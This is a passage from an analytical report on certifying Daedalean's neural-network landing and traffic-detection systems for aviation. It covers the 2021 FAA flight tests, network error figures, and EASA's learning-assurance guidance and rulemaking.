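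That is the worst case, and feedback often corrects errors instead. If the guidance is briefly wrong and the aircraft drifts, the autopilot can correct the drift from the next accurate estimate. This depends on the network staying accurate in the positions its own mistakes lead to. Balduzzi and colleagues' results on this are mixed. They calculated how strongly the estimated position reacts to small errors in the six runway measurements. Within a kilometre of the runway and in line with it, the estimates of distance, altitude and descent angle are robust. But the estimate of sideways deviation is most sensitive to these errors when the aircraft is already far off to one side. Their recordings also contain few approaches that are both steep and far off to one side, since those are dangerous to fly.

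The two reports with EASA simplify the problem by giving the network one image at a time and leaving the rest to conventional software. Cima and colleagues contrast this with an "end-to-end" design, in which a network would move the rudder and ailerons directly from the camera image. In Daedalean's landing system, the correct answer for an image does not depend on how the aircraft got there. Using the network's output to steer the aircraft therefore changes how often each kind of image occurs, but not what counts as an error. Developers who knew the network's error in every part of the operational domain, and not just its average over the whole domain, could then give those figures to a control engineer.

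Neither the hazard assessment for traffic detection nor the landing simulation takes this further step. In the simulation, the two flight paths are fixed, and the filtered estimates do not affect them. Adding an autopilot would take little work, because the program does not use images. But the simulated errors would then have to depend on the aircraft's position and persist over several seconds, instead of following one distribution for the whole approach. Estimating those errors would require deliberately flying faulty approaches, with a safety pilot ready to take over.

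## Flight tests and the attempt to certify a product

Daedalean flew its landing system for the FAA on 31 March 2021, along the Atlantic coast of Florida. A pilot from the avionics maker Avidyne flew the aircraft. The system's guidance appeared only on displays, so the flights tested it in open loop.

The flight tests were part of a research project that ran from September 2020 to September 2021 and led to the 140-page report by Balduzzi and colleagues. The project's main aims were to find out whether the system could help pilots land small private aircraft and whether the W-shaped process could achieve what the FAA wants from its existing certification and development processes.

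The report also lists some narrower goals. The results were meant to inform the FAA's policy on neural networks and its requirements for optional equipment that improves safety. The project was also meant to check whether a camera could replace GPS when the signal fails or someone falsifies it. The flights provide little evidence about whether it could, because the landing system used GPS to help select the runway, and Daedalean later used GPS to judge the system's accuracy. After the runway was selected, however, the camera provided the guidance.

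### Two flights in Florida

Daedalean mounted a camera under the right wing of an experimental Cessna 182 and ran the networks on an onboard graphics processor. It invited two FAA staff to observe from the cabin, and others followed by video call.

The system differed from the intended product. The computer was so slow that the runway detector ran only once every 1.4 seconds, or on about one image in eight. Daedalean had switched off the monitor that detects unfamiliar images because it was unfinished. The filter that smooths the position estimates contained extra monitoring that Balduzzi and colleagues don't describe.

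The runways were at three airports, and Daedalean had trained the networks on some of them. An "L" or "R" marks the left or right runway of a parallel pair:

| Runway | Approaches in the training data | Test approaches | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sebastian 10 | 25 | 4 | Midday, clear | Guidance on all four, with short losses on two |
| Vero Beach 12L | 0 | 4 | Midday, clear | Guidance on two, none on two |
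| Melbourne 9L | 4 | 1 | Daylight, 8° descent | Guidance |
| Vero Beach 12R | 0 | 3 | Low sun, severe glare | Guidance on all three |
| Sebastian 23 | 2 | 7 | Evening, until after sunset | Guidance, starting later as the light faded |
| Melbourne 9L | 4 | 1 | Near darkness | None |

The report's summary counts 18 approaches, which appears to leave out the landing at the end of each flight.

On the first approach to Sebastian, guidance began 1.9 nautical miles from the runway and mostly stayed within 0.3° of the path given by GPS. GPS could not have confirmed much closer agreement, because Balduzzi and colleagues assume it may be off by 10 metres. They measure the descent angle from a point 1,000 metres beyond the threshold, so a 10-metre error in height corresponds to about 0.12° at 2 nautical miles from the runway and 0.37° at 0.3 nautical miles. Daedalean corrected the GPS altitude afterwards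 using the height at touchdown, which removes a constant error but not one that changed during the approach.

The pilot deliberately turned sharply on the second and fourth approaches, and the system lost the runway for a few seconds each time. It had to extrapolate the runway's position for 1.4 seconds between detections, and a turning aircraft can shift the whole image in that time. Balduzzi and colleagues expect faster hardware to make such losses highly unlikely, which is plausible, but the flights did not test it.

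On two of the four approaches to Vero Beach 12L, the system detected several runways, including a parallel one that came into view first, and never settled on the right one. Its uncertainty estimates were very high, so it gave no guidance, which is the correct response when the target runway is ambiguous. In the product, a pilot would confirm the runway on the display, but an autonomous aircraft would need another way to choose.

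The report gives conflicting accounts only of the evening flight. Balduzzi and colleagues write that guidance on Sebastian 23 began 1.4 nautical miles out at first, then progressively closer to the runway, but always more than 1 nautical mile away. They also record a comment from the FAA's pilots that the system did not detect the runway in evening conditions, although the pilots could see it. The comment may refer to the last landing at Melbourne, when the system gave no guidance.

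The system needed more light than the pilots did. Its camera had a fixed aperture and an exposure of at most 5 milliseconds, so its images were darker than the scene looked to the people on board. A longer exposure would brighten the images but could also blur them, and Daedalean would have to check the network's accuracy again because its input would have changed. Some of these approaches took place after sunset, outside the system's operating limits, which require the sun to be at least 5° above the horizon. The failure at Melbourne therefore broke no requirement, and the good results after sunset show that the system can work somewhat beyond its limits.

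Guidance that starts late also helps the pilot less. At 80 knots, guidance that starts at 1.9 nautical miles and stops at 0.3 lasts 72 seconds. If it starts at 1 nautical mile, it lasts about 30 seconds.

### What so few approaches can show

Balduzzi and colleagues sort the system's failures into five categories: false runways, missed runways, interrupted tracks, late detection and incorrect guidance. Two flights produced at least a mild example of nearly every category. The system briefly mistook a river with two bridges for a runway, lost the runway in sharp turns, detected it late in poor light and slightly underestimated the distance when the database gave the wrong runway width. These failures are the most useful result of the flights because engineers can work on the cause of each one. Daedalean also learned about the parallel runways and the slow detector, all in a little over three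 hours in the air.

The flights are much weaker evidence of how often such failures occur. Even if none of the 18 approaches counts as seriously wrong guidance that the pilot failed to notice, the rate of such failures could still be as high as about 15% per approach, at 95% confidence. The maximum rate allowed for the lightest class of aeroplane is about 1 in 10,000, or 1,500 times lower.

For runways outside the training data, the system gave guidance on five of seven approaches. These were not independent trials, because all seven were at one airport and both failures had the same cause. Even if they had been independent, the true failure rate could be anywhere between 4% and 71%.

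Besides their presence in the training data, the runways differed in width and markings. Vero Beach 12R is 32 metres wide and has full precision-runway markings, whereas 12L is 23 metres wide and has simpler ones. The system did well on 12R in severe glare and failed half the time on 12L in clear weather. A wide, well-marked runway may be easier for the system, or 12R may have drawn the detector away from 12L.

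Success on Sebastian 10 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Daedalean had flown 25 approaches to this runway before the demonstration specifically to collect training data. At about 540 images per approach, roughly 13,500 of its 200,000 real images showed this runway. The demonstration is a fair test of a product that its maker trains on every runway it will serve, but it provides little evidence about a product that pilots can use at any airfield.

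Future Transport-News' *Land Safely! Daedalean's Visual Landing System* (2021) presents a company video of eight landings from one day in March 2021, with labels showing whether the system had been trained on each runway. If the landings come from the demonstration, the video shows fewer than half of its approaches.

### The errors behind the guidance

Balduzzi and colleagues also tested the runway extractor, the network that measures the runway's geometry, on recorded images. Its errors on unfamiliar runways were very uneven across its six outputs:

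| Output | Median error, random held-back images | Median error, runways absent from training | Errors within one estimated standard deviation, runways absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishing point, horizontal | 0.6 pixels | 2.9 pixels | 49% |
| Vanishing point, vertical | 1.6 pixels | 16.8 pixels | 23% |
| Inclination angle | 0.4° | 0.9° | 70% |
| Left-right angle | 0.4° | 1.7° | 22% |
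| Bisector angle | 0.6° | 1.0° | 78% |
| Distance to the threshold | 1.6 pixels | 17.3 pixels | 27% |

Only two of the angles reach the expected 68% in the last column.

The vertical position of the vanishing point and the distance to the threshold have almost the same error, including on the approaches at Brno, where the errors are 6.2 and 5.8 pixels. Both errors probably come from a single mistake by the network, since the threshold distance seems to be measured from the vanishing point. If so, estimating the vanishing point's height in the image more accurately would reduce both. Balduzzi and colleagues worry more about the left-right angle, because the calculated position of the aircraft is fairly sensitive to it.

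These figures make the good results at Vero Beach 12R somewhat surprising. The filter may have removed many of the errors, or the runway may have been easy. The validation set has only about 2,000 images, the equivalent of fewer than four complete approaches. Neither the flights nor the recorded images are enough to establish how well the system handles a new runway, but the recorded images give more reason for caution. Balduzzi and colleagues write that the system needs further development for unseen runways.

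They also looked at the images with the largest errors. Far from the runway, its two edges look almost parallel, so a tiny error in the angle between them greatly shifts the point where they meet. Very close to the runway, the view changes quickly from one image to the next, and the training data contained few such images. The close-range problem lies outside the system's operating limits, but the long-range problem lies partly inside them, since the detector must work from 2 nautical miles.

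### The monitor that stayed switched off

The monitor that Daedalean disabled for the flights has two parts. The first checks whether a rough position from satellite or inertial navigation is within the operating limits, and compares image properties, such as brightness, with the values in the requirements or the development data.

The second uses the four copies of the extractor network. For each image $x$, their combined outputs give a table $V(x)$ of 36 numbers that describes the uncertainty of the six measurements and how their errors go together. The monitor divides each entry by the typical uncertainties $\bar\sigma_i$ and $\bar\sigma_j$ of the two measurements over the training images and calculates the overall size of the result:

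$$\text{score}(x)=\left\|\left(\frac{V_{ij}(x)}{\bar\sigma_i\,\bar\sigma_j}\right)_{1\le i,j\le 6}\right\|$$

The monitor rejects an image if its score is above a threshold. Balduzzi and colleagues suggest setting the threshold at a high percentile of the scores in training. At the 99th percentile, the monitor would reject about 1% of ordinary images, or one every 17 seconds at six images a second. The tracking software can bridge a gap of one image.

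The score can also be high for an image that is merely hard, such as one of a very distant runway. Balduzzi and colleagues mention an alternative that uses only the disagreement between the four networks. But both versions depend on uncertainty estimates that were much too small on new runways. The estimates may still rise enough there to trigger an alarm, as the filter's estimates did at Vero Beach 12L. The flights could not test this because the monitor was off.

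### How far the project tried the W-shaped process

Balduzzi and colleagues state that this was not a full certification exercise, partly for confidentiality reasons. They explain each step of the W-shaped process and apply it to one of the two networks, showing training for the runway detector and verification for the extractor.

They describe four rounds of training for the detector in simplified form. In the first, the error on the training images fell while the error on the validation images rose, a sign that the network was memorising. In the second, they used a smaller network and altered the training images more strongly. Both errors fell but stayed too high. In the third, they varied the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights. This nearly closed the gap between the two errors, but the network still missed its target, and the validation error rose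 again towards the end. In the fourth, further image alterations and a lower learning rate brought both errors down to the target.

This is a clear account of ordinary practice that an authority could follow. It also shows how much a team learns from the validation images before it is satisfied. The missing test set matters because the validation images had influenced every choice by the fourth round.

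The implementation steps were also incomplete. Daedalean converted the trained networks with the free compiler Apache TVM and ran them under Linux on hardware that it did not intend to certify. It did not need to round or remove any weights. It therefore did not have to address the difficult questions about moving a network to approved flight hardware.

The part of the report most relevant to the FAA's processes is a comparison with DO-178C, which groups its objectives into ten tables. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that four of these tables apply to a neural network without additional evidence: checking the high-level requirements, managing versions, assuring quality and communicating with the authority. The other six need additions. For planning, the developers would write standards for the data and the network's design. For testing, they would run the test set on both the training computer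 and the flight computer. They would show that the test images cover the operating conditions, in addition to showing that the tests cover the code, as DO-178C requires. They would explain to the authority how they intend to do all this in a Plan for Learning Aspects of Certification.

They also propose dividing a system's requirements among software, hardware and data. No component may have only data requirements, since nobody could verify it without the program or chip that runs the network. This fits the 2021 report's conclusion that the final guarantee has to come from the network as it runs on the aircraft.

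The comparison shows that learning assurance can be documented in a form that certification engineers know, but not that the evidence is sufficient. A reviewer can confirm that test set results were supplied whether the network is good or poor, and the performance required to pass depends on the safety assessment.

### What the FAA concluded

The FAA published the report on 23 May 2022, according to Future Transport-News' *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA*. A notice at the front states that the findings are those of the authors, do not necessarily represent the agency's views and do not constitute FAA policy. Daedalean carried out the work, so the report contains no FAA verdict on whether the W-shaped process meets its intent, although that was one of the two main aims. The only clear judgement from the FAA's own people is the pilots' comment about the evening approaches.

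Publicity for the project was more confident, with AVweb (2022) summarising the announcement as saying that the flights had demonstrated robust performance on trained and untrained runways under challenging conditions. That is a fair description of the results at Vero Beach 12R, but not at 12L. Balduzzi and colleagues say that the system "performed well" and that they understood its failures well. At least for runways outside the training data, their claim to understand the failures has better support than their claim of good performance.

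### PilotEye and Ailumina Vista

Daedalean's first candidate for approval was its traffic detector. In July 2021, Avidyne and Daedalean announced PilotEye. O'Connor reported in *Avidyne, Daedalean To Develop AI-Based Avionics Vision Systems* that it would look for everything from other aircraft to emergency landing sites, and that the partners' first systems would also include positioning and landing guidance. The version that went forward for certification detects traffic and other airborne objects, such as gliders, birds and parachutes.

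Avidyne applied to the FAA for a supplemental type certificate in December 2021, according to Daedalean's staff in Future Transport-News' *Behind the Scenes*. Daedalean supplies the technology. A supplemental type certificate approves a change to an already approved aircraft design, such as installing new equipment. EASA validates the application at the same time, checking the work for approval in Europe instead of starting again later. Avidyne had certified traffic advisory systems before, but none that used neural networks.

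A second version, Ailumina Vista, is for helicopters. AIN's *Situational Intelligence Empowering Pilots, Enabling Uncrewed Flight*, a promotional article from June 2025, gives assurance level C for both versions. For each, one agency certifies while the other validates.

For the lightest aeroplanes, the FAA's guidance accepts level C even for failing to detect an aircraft on a collision course. Helicopters have separate certification rules, so level C needs a separate justification there. The public accounts of Ailumina Vista do not include one.

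The performance claims come from Daedalean. AIN's article says that the system sees farther and better than a pilot and can identify an object from a few pixels in one image, but it gives no rate of missed aircraft or false alarms. The distance at which an object is a few pixels wide depends on its size. With the camera from the 2021 report and a 70-degree view, a light aircraft is three pixels wide at about 10 kilometres, and a half-metre drone at about 500 metres. An aircraft flying at 60 metres a second would cover the 500 metres in roughly eight seconds, during which the pilot must notice the alert, find the drone and turn.

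AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye*, from the magazine of the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, reports that the system tolerates some dirt, fog and rain on the lens but gets worse as visibility falls. Daedalean is therefore working on adding infrared cameras and similar sensors. Its chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, told the magazine that the system is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. AOPA concluded that the system is always predictable, which goes too far. Determinism lets engineers replay a recorded flight and get the same result, which is valuable after an accident. But the camera will practically never take the same image twice, and determinism doesn't show how the system will respond to an image that nobody has tested.

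### Audits and a moving date

Authorities usually examine airborne software in four audits, which the FAA calls stages of involvement. The first normally covers the plans, the second the development work, and the third verification, while the fourth checks that everything is complete before approval. According to AIN, FAA and EASA delegations had made several week-long visits to Daedalean's offices by June 2025 and had completed two of the four audits. Daedalean expected a certificate by the end of that year.

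AOPA repeated the count in the autumn and wrote that the third audit would begin in summer 2025. That left about six months for the third and fourth audits, after about three and a half years on everything before them. The schedule was optimistic, especially since the remaining audits contain the hardest part. At the third audit of a conventional project, the authority checks whether tests show that the software meets its requirements. For PilotEye, it would have to decide whether statistical results from a set of images can show this.

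All public information about the audits appears to come from Daedalean. Its account may well be accurate, since an applicant has little reason to invent a visit by two regulators. But the company had reasons to be optimistic about the date, and a completed audit does not mean the authority has accepted the method. Gouverneur told AOPA that practical testing of the new concepts had not begun before this project, and that the FAA and EASA were watching each other's progress to stay aligned. If so, the agencies were working out their method on this product, which would explain part of the delay.

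Neither agency appears to have announced a certificate for PilotEye or Ailumina Vista by the end of 2025, or by early October 2026, almost five years after Avidyne applied. There are thus no approved operating limits to compare with the operational domain in the 2021 report, and no public decision on how many test images or encounters an authority would accept.

Another learned function may have been certified first. Dubois's *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, in Aviation Week, reported that EASA's first approvals might be for runway overrun alerting and then for traffic detection, both within 12 months. An overrun alerting system warns the crew if the aircraft is unlikely to stop before the end of the runway. It can work from a small number of measurements, such as speed, position and wind, each with limits that engineers can state. That would make it easier to assure than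 a network that processes 12-megapixel images. AOPA wrote in autumn 2025 that no safety-critical AI had yet won certification for civil aviation, though an overrun alerting system may have done so since.

### A flight without satellite navigation

In 2025, Daedalean and Moog, an American aerospace company, flew a Bell OH-58 helicopter to test uses that were further from approval. AIN describes "closed-loop, GPS-free autonomous navigation", in which Daedalean's system worked out the helicopter's position from features on the ground and passed it to Moog's flight management system. Unlike in the Florida flights, the system's output was used to guide the aircraft.

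The landing site was marked with an AprilTag, a printed pattern similar to a QR code, which made the task easier because ordinary software can recognise it. The system then sent the site to the flight management system as a waypoint. Finding unmarked sites is left for a later version. AIN's article contrasts the system with GPS approaches, whose horizontal errors it reports can exceed 5 metres, but gives no error figure for the system itself.

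### The sale to Destinus

Destinus, a Dutch maker of unmanned aircraft for civil and military use, agreed to buy Daedalean in August 2025. ASDNews' *Destinus Acquires Daedalean to Expand Artificial Intelligence Capabilities in Flight Systems* (2025) gives the price as 180 million Swiss francs, about 225 million US dollars, in cash and shares. ASDNews (2025) reported the purchase's completion on 22 December, and Destinus (2026) announced it on 5 January. Daedalean is now the group's centre for AI engineering and research on autonomy and perception.

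Destinus says that the Daedalean team will keep supporting civil aviation, including pilot assistance, and that the purchase will greatly speed up defence applications, such as navigation when an enemy jams satellite signals and sensors that guide interceptors to their targets. Avidyne remains the applicant for PilotEye, so the change of owner does not by itself affect the application. But the evidence about the network has to come from Daedalean's engineers, who now have defence work as well. Military drones generally need no certificate from a civil authority, so Destinus can sell products with Daedalean's networks before the FAA or EASA has decided whether learning assurance is enough.

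## What EASA accepted, what it left open and what entered its rules

The joint reports contain ideas that EASA's staff developed with Daedalean. EASA's concept paper, a guidance document first issued in 2021, sets out what the agency expects from applicants. Regulations and the conditions EASA sets for a particular product determine what an applicant must do, so an idea from the reports can appear in the concept paper without becoming binding.

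### What EASA said about the reports

When the 2020 report came out, EASA called the W-shaped process a "key enabler" for certifying machine learning in safety-critical applications, which is a weaker claim than calling it sufficient. EASA added that it still had to generalise and complement the guidelines, which were based on a single use case.

A year later, EASA wrote that the second project had reached a conclusion on flight hardware, explainability and safety assessment. The partners' conclusions on hardware included unsolved problems, among them that training software may be impossible to qualify and that graphics processors are hard to approve.

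Some of the same people worked on the reports and the concept paper. Guillaume Soudain, who runs EASA's AI programme, co-wrote the 2021 report and is the named author of the concept paper. Cima and colleagues write that the two activities ran in parallel and benefited from each other. This gave Daedalean unusual influence over guidance also meant for its competitors. EASA limited that influence by inviting public comments on a draft until the end of June 2021, and it later ran a similar project on automatic taxiing with Boeing.

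### What an applicant has to follow

EASA published the first edition of its concept paper, *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications*, in December 2021 and the second, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, in March 2024. Both consist mainly of numbered objectives, such as LM-04 for the learning process. For most objectives, EASA describes an "anticipated" means of compliance, a method it expects to accept. It also warns that the objectives are not yet definitive or detailed guidance, and that following them does not guarantee approval.

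EU aviation regulations bind everyone. EASA's specifications and acceptable means of compliance rank below them and describe one recognised way to meet a regulation. An applicant may propose another way but has to convince EASA that it works. The concept paper ranks below all of these.

The paper can still become binding within a single project. EASA says it may refer to the paper in a Certification Review Item, a document in which the agency and an applicant agree how a particular product will meet the rules. A company could therefore have to meet one of the objectives years before any regulation contains it. These documents are not usually public, so its competitors might never learn the terms.

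### Which ideas reached the concept paper

EASA adopted the W-shaped process almost unchanged in its concept paper. The 2021 edition's chapter on learning assurance follows the steps of the W in order, from data management to the final check of data and learning. EASA set 13 objectives for the learning steps in 2021 and 15 in 2024.

One addition came from splitting the objectives on stability and robustness. Applicants now have to show three things separately:

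- Training gives a similar result when the data or the random starting point changes.
- The trained model's answers stay stable under small disturbances, such as sensor noise, throughout its domain.
- The model copes with adverse conditions, including snow and fog, inputs from outside the domain, and inputs that somebody has designed to fool it.

Daedalean's landing system already offers some evidence for the first point, because it contains four copies of the same network trained from different starting points. The other new objective is to describe the final model in writing before converting it for the flight computer, so that engineers can compare the converted version with the description.

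In 2024, EASA lists the operational design domain, which describes the conditions for the learned component in detail, and explainability among the concepts that are new for data-driven AI. Cima and colleagues had distinguished between what developers need to know and what pilots need to know. EASA covered both in one chapter in 2021, then moved the developers' part to assurance and the pilots' part to human factors. This division is sensible because the two groups use explanations for different purposes, with a map of influential pixels serving developers and an enlarged picture of a helicopter serving pilots.

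EASA also took a data check from the 2020 report, the distribution discriminator. This function estimates the probability that a data set comes from the intended distribution, which should be high for data from that distribution and low for other data. EASA likes the method because nobody has to label the images, but the test of whether other data gets a low probability still depends on which unfamiliar images the applicant chooses.

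To check that the data are complete, EASA suggests dividing the domain into boxes, one for each combination of conditions, and counting the data in each box. It concedes that this may not scale, and the landing system's list of conditions would produce millions of boxes.

Another objective, LM-03, covers the software and computers used for training. Applicants have to state how much credit they claim for this environment, meaning how far their argument relies on it, and qualify it accordingly. This looks like a workable way to handle TensorFlow, whose correctness nobody can guarantee. An applicant that claims no credit for the training software and repeats its tests on the flight computer should have much less to qualify.

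Cima and colleagues expected EASA to include the traffic detector as a worked example in updated guidance, but neither edition of the guidance has it among its use cases. Both editions include the landing system, and its section grew from about 7 pages to 14. Applicants therefore have no published example of how to meet the objectives for traffic detection, the partners' harder case, which involves unknown aircraft and rare encounters.

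### The objective on generalization bounds

In 2021, objective LM-04 was that "the applicant should provide quantifiable generalisation guarantees". In 2024, EASA replaced "guarantees" with "bounds", which is more accurate because the mathematics gives no guarantee about a particular flight.

The accepted methods hardly changed. Both editions give the VC bound and mention compressing the model to get a stronger result. Citing the 2020 report, EASA acknowledges that neural networks and other large models often need an impractical amount of data before such a bound is small enough to use. It leaves open the possibility that sharper bounds could become usable.

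Until then, EASA lets applicants use bounds obtained during testing that don't depend on the model's complexity. EASA notes that these bounds need a large test set in addition to the training data. This relaxation was already in the 2021 edition, so EASA had accepted from the start that the theory in the 2020 report would not be enough for the networks that report covered.

A test set can be used to meet the objective, even though the objective concerns the gap between a network's performance in training and in operation. Suppose a network is wrong on 0.5% of its training images and on 1% of 100,000 independent test images. With 99.9% confidence, its real error rate is below about 1.6%, so the gap is below about 1.1 percentage points.

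EASA gives no figure for an acceptable gap or for the confidence. In the 2024 edition, it leaves applicants to choose and document the acceptable levels for the learning metrics. It could hardly set them in one document that covers every kind of aviation software. But a company that provides a bound with a margin of 10 percentage points would comply just as well as one whose margin is 0.1, so the limit has to come from the safety assessment.

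The relaxation also causes a problem with a later objective (LM-13 in 2021, LM-14 in 2024), under which applicants must verify the anticipated bounds on the test set. This makes sense for a bound that comes from theory, since the test could show that it was wrong. But the check is circular if the bound comes from the test set itself, because the test error plus a margin is always higher than the test error.

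Applicants could avoid this by committing to a limit before testing. For example, a company could commit to showing, with 99.9% confidence, that the real error rate is at most 2%, using 100,000 independent images. The network would pass only if it erred on no more than about 1,400 of them. The company couldn't then adjust the limit to fit the result, so a failure would be meaningful.

EASA expected its research project MLEAP to refine the methods for both objectives. The project ended two months after the 2024 edition came out. It found complexity bounds inconclusive for deep networks, which gives EASA little reason to withdraw the relaxation.

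Applicants will find it harder to provide any bounds for unsupervised learning, where the training data are not labelled with correct answers. This is one reason EASA currently limits such applications to components at level D, the lowest level with any objectives, and at the equivalent levels in air traffic management.

### Two weak points in the wording

The first weak point is the independence of the test set. In 2021, EASA wanted applicants with highly critical applications to sample the test set independently of the other data. In 2024, it extended the requirement to all safety-related applications but asked applicants to *allocate* the test set independently, explaining that it should share no data points with the other sets.

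The new version covers more products but is easier to satisfy. If a team assigns the images of one approach to the sets at random, no image is in two sets, but many test images will be almost identical to training images. Daedalean's randomly held-back images met the 2024 condition, but the median error on them was less than a tenth of the error on new runways. EASA says the independence requirements should be stricter for more critical applications, so its certification staff could still ask for separate flights or airports. The example would be better in the guidance itself.

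The second concerns bias and variance. In statistics, the variance of a learning method is how much the trained model changes with the training data, and high variance is a sign of memorising. Under LM-08, EASA measures bias as the mean of the errors on the training data and variance as their spread. A network that had memorised every training image would have zero for both and pass LM-08. Other objectives would reveal the memorising, because EASA also asks for results on the validation and test sets and an estimate of variance for the type of model.

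### Levels of AI

The editions of the concept paper also differ in which systems they cover. EASA sorts systems by the relationship between the AI and the person using it. EASA (2026) described the levels in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that September:

| Level | EASA's description, shortened | Daedalean's systems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automated gathering and analysis of information, without contact with the user or a link to decisions | None |
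| 1 | Assistance to a person in gathering information, analysing it or deciding | Traffic or landing guidance on a pilot's display |
| 2 | Automatic decisions or actions under human oversight | Probably landing guidance that feeds an autopilot while a pilot watches |
| 3 | Automated operation with little or no human intervention at the time | Traffic detection on an aircraft without a pilot |

EASA itself has classified the pilot version of the landing system. The other entries in the last column follow from its definitions.

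The AI level depends on who makes the decisions, whereas the design assurance level depends on the consequences of a failure. The steering system that Paul and colleagues studied needs design assurance level A even with a pilot on board, although its AI level would be lower than an autonomous aircraft's.

The 2021 edition of the concept paper covers only Level 1, and the 2024 edition adds Level 2. So EASA had no guidance for fully autonomous aircraft when Cima and colleagues described a traffic detector for them in May 2021, and it published a first draft of such guidance five years later.

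### The 2026 draft

EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), it is the last edition planned under the current AI roadmap. It adds Level 3, symbolic AI (systems that reason from explicit knowledge) and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards or penalties.

The closed-loop problem may enter EASA's guidance through reinforcement learning. A reinforcement learning system's actions determine what it encounters next, so a fixed set of recorded examples cannot represent its operation. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft's opening chapters, reports that the left half of the W-shaped process now covers managing scenarios and knowledge as well as data. A landing network that steers through an autopilot would also benefit from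 tests on whole scenarios, even though it learned from labelled images.

According to the blog's summary, EASA acknowledges that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learning system, and aims instead for uncertainty that developers have limited and can manage. EASA reportedly calls the operational domain and the operational design domain a "proxy" for tracing. Evidence that a network works throughout a declared domain thus takes the place of evidence that each line of code has a purpose, which is the central idea of the 2020 report.

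If the blog's account is right, the draft contains two further ideas that would matter to Daedalean's products. The first is credit for a net safety benefit. Certification normally considers only what happens when a system fails. Under the proposal, a system shown to make flying safer overall could receive an assurance level one step lower, for example C instead of B. An EASA board would decide, and the credit would not apply to the most severe failure conditions or below a set minimum.

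A traffic display for pilots is a natural candidate for the credit that lowers the assurance level, because the display can show gliders that TCAS misses. An autonomous traffic detector would gain nothing from the credit, because its unnoticed failures can be catastrophic. If pilots relied on the display and watched the sky less, some of the benefit would disappear, but the system would keep the lower assurance level. The credit will test the principle EASA stated at the conference in September, that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations".

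The second idea is to count experience from shadow operations, in which a system runs on ordinary flights to gather data while nobody relies on its output. This would help with two of the most serious gaps in the evidence, because ordinary flights represent real conditions much better than flights that a company plans, and a fleet makes far more of them. If 300 aircraft each made 100 approaches a year, they would complete 30,000 in a year, enough to show a landing failure rate below 1 in 10,000 if none failed.

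For traffic, it would take much longer. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that an aircraft meets traffic without a transponder on a collision course once in 10,000 flight hours. A thousand aircraft flying 300 hours a year would have 30 such encounters a year, which is enough for a pilot display in the lightest class of aeroplane. An autonomous aircraft in that class would need 300 encounters, which would take ten years, and a pilot display in a large aeroplane would need 3,000, which would take a century.

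Someone would also have to find the aircraft that the network missed, because its output doesn't record them. At one image a second, 300,000 flight hours produce about a billion images. Labelling them at 20 seconds each would take six million hours, so a second sensor, such as radar, would have to pick out the moments worth checking. Shadow flights also can't show how a network behaves when it steers, because nobody acts on its output during them.

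### The proposed rules of November 2025

EASA took its first step towards rules on 10 November 2025, when it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. The notice responds to the EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence. The Act sets requirements for high-risk systems on matters such as data quality, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Its Article 108 changes the EU's basic aviation regulation so that future aviation rules take these requirements into account, but the Act does not apply them directly to aircraft.

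EASA describes the proposal as a set of detailed specifications on trustworthy AI that would first cover the aviation domains named in Article 108 and could later cover others. The joint reports could eventually affect the law through this rulemaking task, RMT.0742. In the terms of reference, EASA bases the work on the 2024 edition of the concept paper and divides it into three parts: a general framework, the means of compliance and guidance that go with it, and changes to the rules of each domain.

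The 2024 edition includes the W-shaped process, the operational design domain and LM-04 with its relaxation, so all three are under consideration, though they may not all keep their present wording. EASA's slides on the proposal list the concept paper's objectives alongside the Act's requirements and mark which ones the agency keeps and which it moves. For instance, EASA moves overreliance to its human factors material.

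One of the Act's requirements on those slides concerns biases in the data, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs. The legislators were presumably thinking of discrimination, as when police patrol where a system predicts crime and therefore record more crime there. But the description also fits an autopilot that steers using camera images. EASA could use this requirement to ask for closed-loop evidence, although nothing suggests that it intends to.

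According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* (2025), the consultation ran for three months, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to build the general framework into the regulations of each domain. Applicants for cockpit systems are waiting for that second proposal. EASA's September 2026 conference paper still describes the first as a proposal and does not mention a second.

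### The industry standard and the FAA

For ordinary software, most of the detailed guidance comes from DO-178C, a standard that engineers in industry and government wrote together. It has no legal force of its own, but EASA and the FAA each recognise it as an acceptable means of compliance.

The planned equivalent for machine learning is a single text with two numbers, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE, known as WG-114 and G-34, is responsible for it. The 2020 report surveyed the committee's work, and EASA named that work in both editions of the concept paper as a source for completing its means of compliance. In March 2024, EASA still described the standard as under way. Until it is finished and recognised, each applicant has to work out much of the detail with the authorities.

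The FAA published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. It distinguishes between systems that finish learning before they enter service and systems that continue learning afterwards, proposes to start with less critical uses, and relies on industry standards where it can. This broadly agrees with EASA's approach, including the preference for fixed weights. The roadmap sets out plans but no requirements. American applicants agree on the evidence for a new technology through issue papers, the FAA's counterpart to EASA's review items. For PilotEye, the two agencies had to find a common position without a finished European or American standard.

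### Arguments about the evidence

Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, published in reaction to EASA's proposal, includes advice that flight training organisations concentrate on Level 1 systems while they wait for EASA to regulate the higher levels. EASA told the magazine that the most significant change was a single framework for all aviation sectors.

Because a single framework has to cover both a program that schedules training and one that looks for gliders, it can require a statistical bound but can hardly specify how small the bound must be. The numerical limits will have to come from standards, guidance for each domain or individual projects.

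People who accept statistical evidence in principle still disagree about what it can replace. EASA and Daedalean let it replace much of the tracing, the Xwing engineers add a search for failures in a simulator, and De Albuquerque Silva and colleagues keep the conventional approach wherever they can. The two 1993 papers remain the harshest criticism, and better training methods do not answer them because their argument is about how many failure-free hours a test would need.

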